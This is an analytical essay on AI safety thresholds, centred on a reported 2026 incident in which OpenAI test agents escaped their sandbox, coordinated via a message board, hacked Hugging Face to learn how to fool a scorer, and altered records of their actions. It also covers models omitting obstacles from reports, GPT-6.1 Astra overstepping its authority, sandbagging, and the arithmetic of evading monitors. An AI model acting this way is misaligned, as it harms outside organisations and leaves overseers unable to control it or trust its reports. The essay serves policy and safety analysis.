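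A model could cause harm before it reaches a threshold for AI research ability. OpenAI's High level describes something like a capable mid-career engineer, but a much weaker assistant can write bad training data or leave a problem out of a report. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI used internally and rated below High for self-improvement, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. So was GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the threshold. OpenAI monitors its frontier models' internal tool use whatever their rating for AI research, and this probably does more to catch sabotage than the research threshold does.

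## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. No criminal took part, and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. OpenAI already had cyber thresholds in force and was treating one of the models as High, so the incident is a fair test of the claim that such a threshold also covers a model acting on its own.

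### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a public set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model must write code that exploits a given software flaw, then retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said that, to measure the most its models could do, it had run them with "reduced cyber refusals" and without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products.

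Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a more restricted form. The other was a research prototype of similar size that only a few OpenAI staff had used. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the prototype did most of the hacking, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

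- **8 July.** Agents reached the public internet and set up the message board.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed online, and shared them.
- **11 July.** Agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.
- **12 July.** They gained administrator-level access to several of its internal systems.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face cut them off.
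- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **19 and 20 July.** An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for its cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They also copied some private data into public datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says its own customers' data wasn't affected.

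In July, OpenAI described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of meeting on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

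### The dispute over the Critical level

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do itself, so they pass the first of the five tests for whether a threshold covers a misaligned model. OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. The argument was over the Critical threshold, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model that reached it.

The dispute depended on the exact wording of the two alternative criteria for the Critical threshold. The first requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and the second requires it to attack a well-defended target in a new way, given only a general goal.

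Several experts told Fortune on 25 July that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, since the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he thought the words "of all severity levels" were open to dispute, because they might require a flaw that gives control of the kernel, the core of an operating system, and nobody could yet say whether the agents had found one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

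OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the level. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a review, and on 28 July it said the results would go to its Safety Advisory Group. In its 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gave no level for the prototype but wrote that "Astra-class" models might have Critical cyber abilities. Astra took no part in the intrusion, but on 19 July agents running on another model in its family gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

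OpenAI's later account contains evidence for both sides. On the first route, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and in software that OpenAI ran. It isn't obvious that these count as "many" systems, and some of the agents' access came from logins that people had carelessly published. The kernel flaw that agents used on OpenAI's machines on 19 July was already public, so it doesn't settle Johnston's question.

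The second route fits better. OpenAI wrote that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which is close to the wording of its own threshold. The agents chose the target themselves, without being given even the general goal of attacking Hugging Face.

The main difficulty with the second route is that hundreds of agents did this together. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. The threshold refers to "the model", which could mean one copy or all of them. Counting all of them makes more sense for a rule about danger, because a criminal or an escaped misaligned model could also run many copies. On that reading, the experts were probably right about the prototype.

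A Critical rating in late July would have changed little for the prototype. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the work that used the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. A rating before the test would have mattered much more, and there was some basis for one. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI staff discovered this on 5 July, fixed what they had found, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July.

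### What the test measured

These agents wanted the highest score they could get, so the usual worry about testing a misaligned model, that it will hide what it can do, didn't apply. But the score could still have misled OpenAI, because the scorer checked only for the right flag and would have passed an agent that worked out the flag by cheating. The pass rate would then have overstated the agents' skill at the set tasks, and it would not have measured the much more alarming skill they showed in attacking a real company.

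Testers who distrust a score can read the record of what the agent did, but Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had made the record differ from what really happened. The changes they saw were small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may cover different records. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they couldn't address the difference.

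The investigation was possible because the agents didn't disguise their reasoning, which OpenAI says was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

The design of the test also affected the agents' behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

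After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In early experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Behavior in the July setting is therefore poor evidence of what a customer's copy would do, but it does show how the copies OpenAI was running behaved, and those copies did the damage.

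### Safeguards that were off, missing or aimed at users

OpenAI had most of the relevant safeguards in July, but had not applied them to this test.

| Safeguard | In the July test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Reduced | No result given |
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Off | They would have flagged the models' answers |
| Normal product instructions and software | Not in use | They can cut attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold |
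| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not in use | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning | Not running on these tests | It would have raised an alert before the breach |
| Isolation from the internet | On | It failed |
| Ordinary security alerts | On | They went off on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

The classifiers illustrate a problem with safeguards designed for human attackers. In ExploitGym, a model has to write attack code, so the classifiers would have flagged a legitimate answer as readily as a break-in, and OpenAI couldn't have run the test with them on. The reviewing model and the monitoring of reasoning check whether the agent is staying within its task, so OpenAI could have kept both on without spoiling the measurement.

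Misuse safeguards even hindered the victim. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models they tried first refused to handle the attack code. Those models had their full refusals in place, while the attacking agents were running with reduced ones. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from China that they could run themselves.

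Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

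In OpenAI's later replay, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company as believing that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". But in June the responders had both the warning and the time, so the new presumption that staff will pause the work after a serious alert is probably as important as the monitoring.

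The replay's starting point is also unclear. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before the first breach of Hugging Face. If the alert came only 30-odd hours before the breach, either OpenAI is counting a later event as the escape or its monitor missed the earlier one.

### Whether the rules applied during a test

The April 2025 framework required misalignment safeguards for a model at High only in "large-scale internal deployment". Only a few staff had used the prototype, so OpenAI could argue that this requirement didn't yet apply. But tens of thousands of agents were running at once in this test, which would count as large-scale if scale means the number of copies acting.

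In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI argued that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That argument wouldn't work here, because these agents had operated for days without human direction. Johnston, speaking to Fortune, asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's best reply would be that a test isn't a deployment. The framework's wording allows that reply, which leaves a gap, since a company is most likely to have removed a model's refusals and classifiers for cyber tests.

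Security controls applied to a High model during testing, but their main purpose is to prevent theft. Only the Critical safeguards would have covered the model's own conduct at that stage, and whether they applied depended on the unsettled question of the prototype's level.

State law added little. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI chose to announce its part on 21 July, the day after it made the connection. Mackenzie Arnold's comment in Transformer suggests that the incident wasn't reportable under the three state laws. If so, OpenAI could have told only Hugging Face without violating them.

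### Whether the harm fits the threshold

The main harm was a cyberattack, which is what a cyber threshold is about. It fell far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent, since nobody was hurt and the known losses are mostly the time several companies spent on repairs. But the agents had administrator-level access to parts of a platform that a large share of the AI industry uses, and someone who wanted to do damage could have done much more with that access.

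The conduct that led up to the attack fits the cyber category less well. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared data, divided up the work and pressed each other to take risks. Some tampered with the record of their own actions. OpenAI's nearest category, undermining safeguards, has no threshold. A cyber threshold could have caught this conduct only indirectly, by requiring someone to watch the agents.

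The same conduct had appeared outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it couldn't open, and it tried and failed to break out to reach them. On 13 May, another agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file.

### Whether the agents were misaligned

If misalignment includes pursuing an intended aim by forbidden means, these agents were misaligned. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. People still disagree about how much the incident shows.

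The milder view is that the agents were just trying too hard. OpenAI first described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of their actions as cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the three outside investigators, argued similarly that hiding information and influencing the evaluator can simply be useful to a system determined to finish its task.

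Later evidence strongly suggests that the agents knew the attack was unauthorized. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was still to find a solution. Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover real companies, but resumed when a fellow agent, with no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. A few refused, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical".

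Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. This doesn't fit well with the view that each agent was only pursuing its own score, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, and other agents recruited them by pointing out that they had nothing to lose.

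The strongest evidence for the milder view is that the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI found little sign that they wanted to mislead people, and Wijk and colleagues saw the same pattern in the agents' reasoning about their transcripts. A model plotting against its developer would presumably care most about deceiving the people who could shut it down.

Hugging Face's servers were equally compromised whichever view of the agent's motive is right. This favours actor-agnostic thresholds, because a threshold based on ability applies whatever the motive. The motive does matter for choosing safeguards. OpenAI is now training its models to stop and say so when a task is broken, which should help with an agent that cheats because it is stuck but would do little about one that wanted to escape anyway.

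### What one case can show

The intrusion disproves the claim that a cyber threshold in force is enough to stop a model from attacking an outsider. It doesn't show that thresholds are useless, because OpenAI hadn't turned on the safeguards that would probably have worked. It also doesn't show how often models attack outsiders. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% used the message board, and most of those were stuck on impossible tasks.

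OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare. But the agents in May were doing ordinary office and science tasks, and the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was only looking up public spending. In all these cases, a model treated an obstacle as part of the problem to solve, and obstacles such as impossible tasks and blocked websites are common.

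Other tests in 2026 went wrong in similar ways, including the evaluations in which Anthropic's models breached real systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, mention that Anthropic's Mythos model also escaped a sandbox to email a researcher about a task. They say the Hugging Face attacker was the long-running model that OpenAI had withdrawn from its staff. That seems unlikely, because OpenAI began training the prototype used in the attack in May or June and was announcing the long-running model's mathematical results in May. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI regards further incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular as separate. The Hugging Face intrusion was unusual for the number of agents involved and how far they got.

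The investigations were limited in what they could establish. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators examined and could remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to search the transcripts. They also used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

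A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum post of the findings, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents, so readers of that report can't check what OpenAI had told the agents not to do.

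The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. That is probably the most important thing to know about them when judging a threshold meant to prevent catastrophes.

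## Ways to extend thresholds to loss of control

OpenAI's cyber threshold was in force when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it didn't stop them. Developers and lawmakers can fix this in three ways. They can write a new capability threshold for loss of control, keep existing thresholds but require misalignment safeguards whenever a model crosses one, or judge how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

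### OpenAI's three tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, OpenAI assigns a model to a tier based on how independently it works, how well it deceives and whether it could take unauthorised action.

| Tier | What the model can do | What it can hide | OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
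| 1 | Reliably finish complex tasks with many steps, but not at close to expert level | Little; it deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it heavily | It underperforms subtly when told to |
| 2 | Match an expert human on complex, sustained tasks | It reliably evades several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning | It plants flaws in software that survive expert review |
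| 3 | Beat even the best human experts on most complex projects, working alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect its evasion of human control, or rule it out | It gains resources against active countermeasures |

The tiers cover much of what OpenAI left on its research list in April 2025, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging. They also cover harms that weapons and cyber thresholds miss. For example, a model with no hacking skill could show a middle-tier ability by hiding errors in its developer's safety research.

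OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" outside AI self-improvement and says they may change substantially. It also attaches no specific safeguards to any tier, so if a model reached the middle tier, OpenAI would have to judge how to respond.

A less obvious problem with the middle tier is that its wording combines expert-level work with skill at hiding. The Hugging Face agents worked for days without direction and took control of another company's server, but they wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI's new monitor caught them when it replayed the record. They probably wouldn't have met the evasion requirement, so a tier for loss of control could have missed the best-known case of it. GPT-6 Astra looks closer to the middle tier, since it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected when testers pushed it to avoid its monitors, although "sometimes" falls short of "reliably".

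### Testing for evasion that nobody can detect

The top tier seems impossible to test for. If testers catch a model evading control, they have shown that they can detect the evasion. If they catch nothing, they can't tell whether the model succeeded or didn't try.

Testers can get around this by instructing the model to misbehave. For example, they tell it to insert a flaw into a piece of software while a monitor without access to that instruction tries to detect the flaw. Because the testers know what the model did, they can count how often the monitor catches it. The test measures only ability, so testers don't need to know whether the model would do this unprompted.

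The result depends heavily on the length of the task. If a monitor catches each bad step independently with probability *d*, a plan of *n* such steps goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

| Chance that the monitor catches one step | Chance that a single step goes unnoticed | Chance that a ten-step plan goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

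A monitor that often misses a single planted flaw can still be good at catching a long plan, because each step gives it another chance. This may be why OpenAI puts the planted flaw in its middle tier and "detailed, multi-step plans" in its top one. But detection may not be independent across steps. A model that found one blind spot in the monitor could use it for all ten steps of a plan, and the plan would then be no more likely to be caught than a single step.

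The test also works only if the model tries its hardest, and a misaligned model might deliberately get caught. Such sandbagging is a worse problem here than in a hacking test, because this test measures skill at fooling testers. Testers can rely less on the model by having human experts or another model play the saboteur. If the experts get most of their planted flaws past the monitor, the developer can't claim that the same monitor would contain a stronger model, even if that model did badly on the test.

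A tier defined this way depends on the monitor as well as the model. The same model could drop a tier if its developer builds a better monitor, or rise a tier if a new training method makes its reasoning harder to read. This is unusual for a capability threshold, but it gives the developer a reason to improve its monitoring.

### Levels at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds so that the company bears the burden of proof. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which may since have been updated, has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which here means working out the means to a goal, including ways around human overseers. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It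 reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's output, including its written reasoning.

The company's planned safeguard at the first level is automated monitoring of that reasoning. By definition, monitoring is no longer enough at the second level, and the company was still researching what would be. So the levels identify when a safeguard has become insufficient, but not what to use next.

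Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. Until February 2026, Anthropic had two. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

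In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced the pair with a broader threshold for models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including AI. The version in force since July still has one threshold for automated research. The separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and what it can access, so a model could cross it by gaining more access without becoming more capable.

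Research ability is reasonable to measure, given Redwood Research's estimates of takeover risk. OpenAI also seems more confident about self-improvement, which it exempts from the "exploratory" label. But Anthropic's research threshold has the same weakness as OpenAI's, since an assistant far less able than either threshold requires could already damage safety research.

### A threshold based on general ability

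On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds that don't name a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends measuring models by "perplexity" alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, so if that mean is a quarter, the perplexity is 4.

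To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can monitor its models' behaviour, because OpenAI finds that models become harder to monitor as they improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

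This design separates when to act from whether a model can evade its monitors. Perplexity is probably also hard to sandbag. Developers train models directly on prediction, so they can calculate perplexity from a model's output without asking the model to attempt anything dangerous.

Perplexity also has weaknesses. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας*, which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki accepts that figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Two models that share a base model and differ only in later training could also behave very differently while scoring about the same on text prediction.

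Altman and Brockman also propose limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. If they are right, good evidence of alignment would not be enough to rule out loss of control. They leave open how to enforce the limits.

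### Requiring misalignment safeguards at existing thresholds

A smaller change would keep the weapons and cyber thresholds as they are and add misalignment safeguards to the response each one requires. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, this would mean adding them at the High threshold for biology, where the company lists none, and no longer limiting them to large-scale internal deployment at the High threshold for cyber.

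OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it began monitoring and isolating Astra more strictly because the model might be Critical for cyber. A finding about hacking ability prompted these measures, but they restrained the model no matter who was directing it.

The main advantage of this repair is that it needs no new science. Testers already know how to run cyber tests, and they wouldn't have to measure deception or decide whether a model is misaligned. A rule with no condition about autonomy would also have prevented the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Anthropic's affirmative case is a precedent for this approach at the research thresholds. Google DeepMind set another in September 2025, when it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research levels.

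The burden falls partly on work that makes models safer. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into its upgraded environments, so the new rules had evidently delayed that work. Some of the burden would also bring little benefit, because a model that crosses a biology threshold by answering questions, with no tools or access to anything, has few ways to act on its own. A sensible version of the rule could apply when a model both crosses a threshold and has tools.

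The repair does nothing about models below every threshold, such as the ones that blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's simulated company. It also makes the misuse and misalignment safeguards depend on the same test, so a model that hid its hacking ability would avoid both.

### Rating the risk from a model's conduct

Anthropic goes further and rates the risk from misalignment directly. It published a trial report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and has since written others for newer models. The reports list ways a misaligned model might contribute to a later catastrophe, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, planting flaws in code, corrupting a successor's training data or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic then weighs the model's tendencies, its abilities and the safeguards around it. In the trial report, it called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".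 METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning.

A rating like this covers harms that need no hacking. It can also rise when a company gives the same model more access, which a capability threshold wouldn't capture. But "very low" doesn't correspond to a known number. In the earlier hypothetical calculation, misalignment safeguards became worth more than better misuse safeguards once the chance that the model would try a catastrophic attack passed one in 200 a year. A company could honestly describe a chance on either side of that figure as very low.

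OpenAI's approach is the safety case, which covers only the setting it is written for. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September cover only reinforcement learning, not staff use or public release.

The guidelines combine rules about conduct with rules about containment:

- **Training.** Developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their tests, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that it doesn't learn to disguise it.
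- **Measurement.** They should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, with set levels that block further progress.
- **Containment.** They should use partly trained versions of their own models to attack the sandboxes, and store transcripts where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A run should pause automatically if no one acknowledges an urgent alert in time.
- **Approval.** Several senior people should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run.

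According to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI also wants the managers who run the training to be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers should be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for, such as writing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. This tracing requirement is directly relevant to hard-to-notice damage to research, which no capability threshold addresses well.

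thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be miles ahead of current practice, but doubts that it would add up to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about an approach that works by listing risks, since the list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He seems right about attempts, because a blocked attempt says as much about a model's tendencies as a successful one.

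Rules like these depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that the industry's underlying problem is its culture, not specific rules or laws. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will find a way. A safety case is easier to game than a test score, because the same company writes the argument and judges it. Giving the head of safety a veto helps only if that person can use it without being punished for it.

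### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest example of a company acting on a model's conduct came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It would proceed without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

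Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks more successfully than its predecessor and was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is done. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent in bounds while still letting it push through obstacles. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff also combined persistence with overstepping.

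Capability thresholds were of little use in this decision because OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest level, and released it. A slightly more capable successor would presumably be at the same level with the same safeguards, and the difference between the two models was in their behavior.

The case is a limited precedent, however. OpenAI didn't publish the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether a competitor's model would pass. According to thezvi, Altman said on CNBC that the decision was made in the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a misaligned model were also an excellent product.

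### Conduct tests that disagree

A standard of conduct needs tests that rank models consistently, but tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have produced opposite rankings. In OpenAI's test with decoy targets, Astra stayed within its task while Sol often didn't. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supplier in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and in some runs it continued after testers told it that anything not on their list was off limits.

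Astra may have completed more attacks than Sol partly because it is more skilled. The institute's figure counts completed attacks, so it combines how often a model tries with how often it succeeds. If both models tried equally often, Astra succeeding 4.6 times as often would account for the whole difference. A conduct score can therefore get worse because a model has become more capable. This doesn't excuse Astra, which sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and did it anyway. The institute also ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

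Anthropic argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, and wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops (Kumari). Records of real misbehaviour would help, but companies choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, commits the company to disclosing examples. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) adds that the company gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. These priorities are useful to researchers but a poor basis for a threshold, because a familiar failure could become common without anything new to report. OpenAI says it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

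The three repairs would have dealt differently with the cases described so far.

| Case | Loss-of-control tier | Misalignment safeguards at High cyber | Standard of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype that attacked Hugging Face | Probably missed it, since the agents didn't hide their reasoning | Covered it, if OpenAI had rated it High and the rule applied to tests | Covered it, if OpenAI had acted on the escapes in May and June |
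| The agent that entered the Medicare portal | Probably missed it | Depends on the rating of a model that OpenAI hasn't named | Worked only afterwards, since OpenAI documented the intrusion weeks later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably the same tier as GPT-6 Astra | Same safeguards as GPT-6 Astra | Kept it from release |

The loss-of-control tier does worst in this table, but the table includes only models that were caught, which favours the other repairs. The tier is meant for a model that would not be caught, and a standard of conduct would be close to useless for such a model.

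### What laws already name

Governments named loss of control before most companies had a threshold for it. The oldest example here is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order defined a class of powerful models by three examples of what they could do: make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". It directed the government to require reports, including test results, from the companies that built the largest such models, but it didn't ban them.

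| Law or code | Weapons and cyberattacks | Other harms by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order (revoked) | Helping non-experts build weapons; automated hacking | Evading human control by deception |
| California, SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human; evading its developer's or user's control |
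| New York, RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025 | Weapons | Acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime in a human |
| EU code of practice | Weapons; cyberattacks | Loss of control, including through misalignment, deception or self-replication; harmful manipulation |

New York has since amended its law to bring it closer to California's. OpenAI's definition of loss of control draws on both the European and Californian texts and includes the list of crimes.

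The list in California's SB 53 includes extortion and theft, so it covers blackmail by an office assistant, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't. The law also sets a far lower bar for harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model cost each victim organisation $1 million and a court treated all the losses as one incident, the damage would pass $1 billion after about 1,000 victims. It would take 200,000 victims to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

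However, these definitions mostly determine what a company must write about, and SB 53 lets the developer decide which safeguards each level of ability requires. The law's one rule about conduct requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that switched off OpenAI's safety alerts in 2026 nearly fit this description, though a company could easily conclude that the risk was not high enough to require a report.

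The EU's code goes further towards judging conduct, because it counts a model's tendencies among the sources of risk that companies should consider. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight (Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*).

### Whether these are still capability thresholds

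A defender of actor-agnostic thresholds can reply that most of this supports the original idea. Evading monitors, hiding flaws in code and working alone for days are all abilities. A dishonest employee could direct a model to put a back door in the company's software, and a misaligned model could do it unasked, so a threshold for that ability covers both. On this view, the list of abilities was too short. The 2023 order put deception in the same definition as weapons and hacking, which is good evidence that one list can include them all. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, still asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation less than three weeks before the company shelved a model because of how it behaved.

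The reply is right that thresholds can cover stealth and autonomy, but adding them to the list means writing the separate rule that the original argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The new entries are also harder to test than the old ones because they include the skills a misaligned model would use to fool its testers.

A longer list of capabilities doesn't determine which safeguards are needed either. Checks on staff might stop the dishonest employee, but they would do nothing about a model that acts without being asked. No list of abilities separates GPT-6.1 Astra from GPT-6 Astra the way OpenAI did. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, might have been rated more dangerous under a fuller list because it was better at finishing tasks. But the list wouldn't have captured that the model misreported its own work. The best defense of capability thresholds is that a low enough ceiling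 would have excluded both models. That would have worked, but it would also have kept GPT-6 Astra from security teams.
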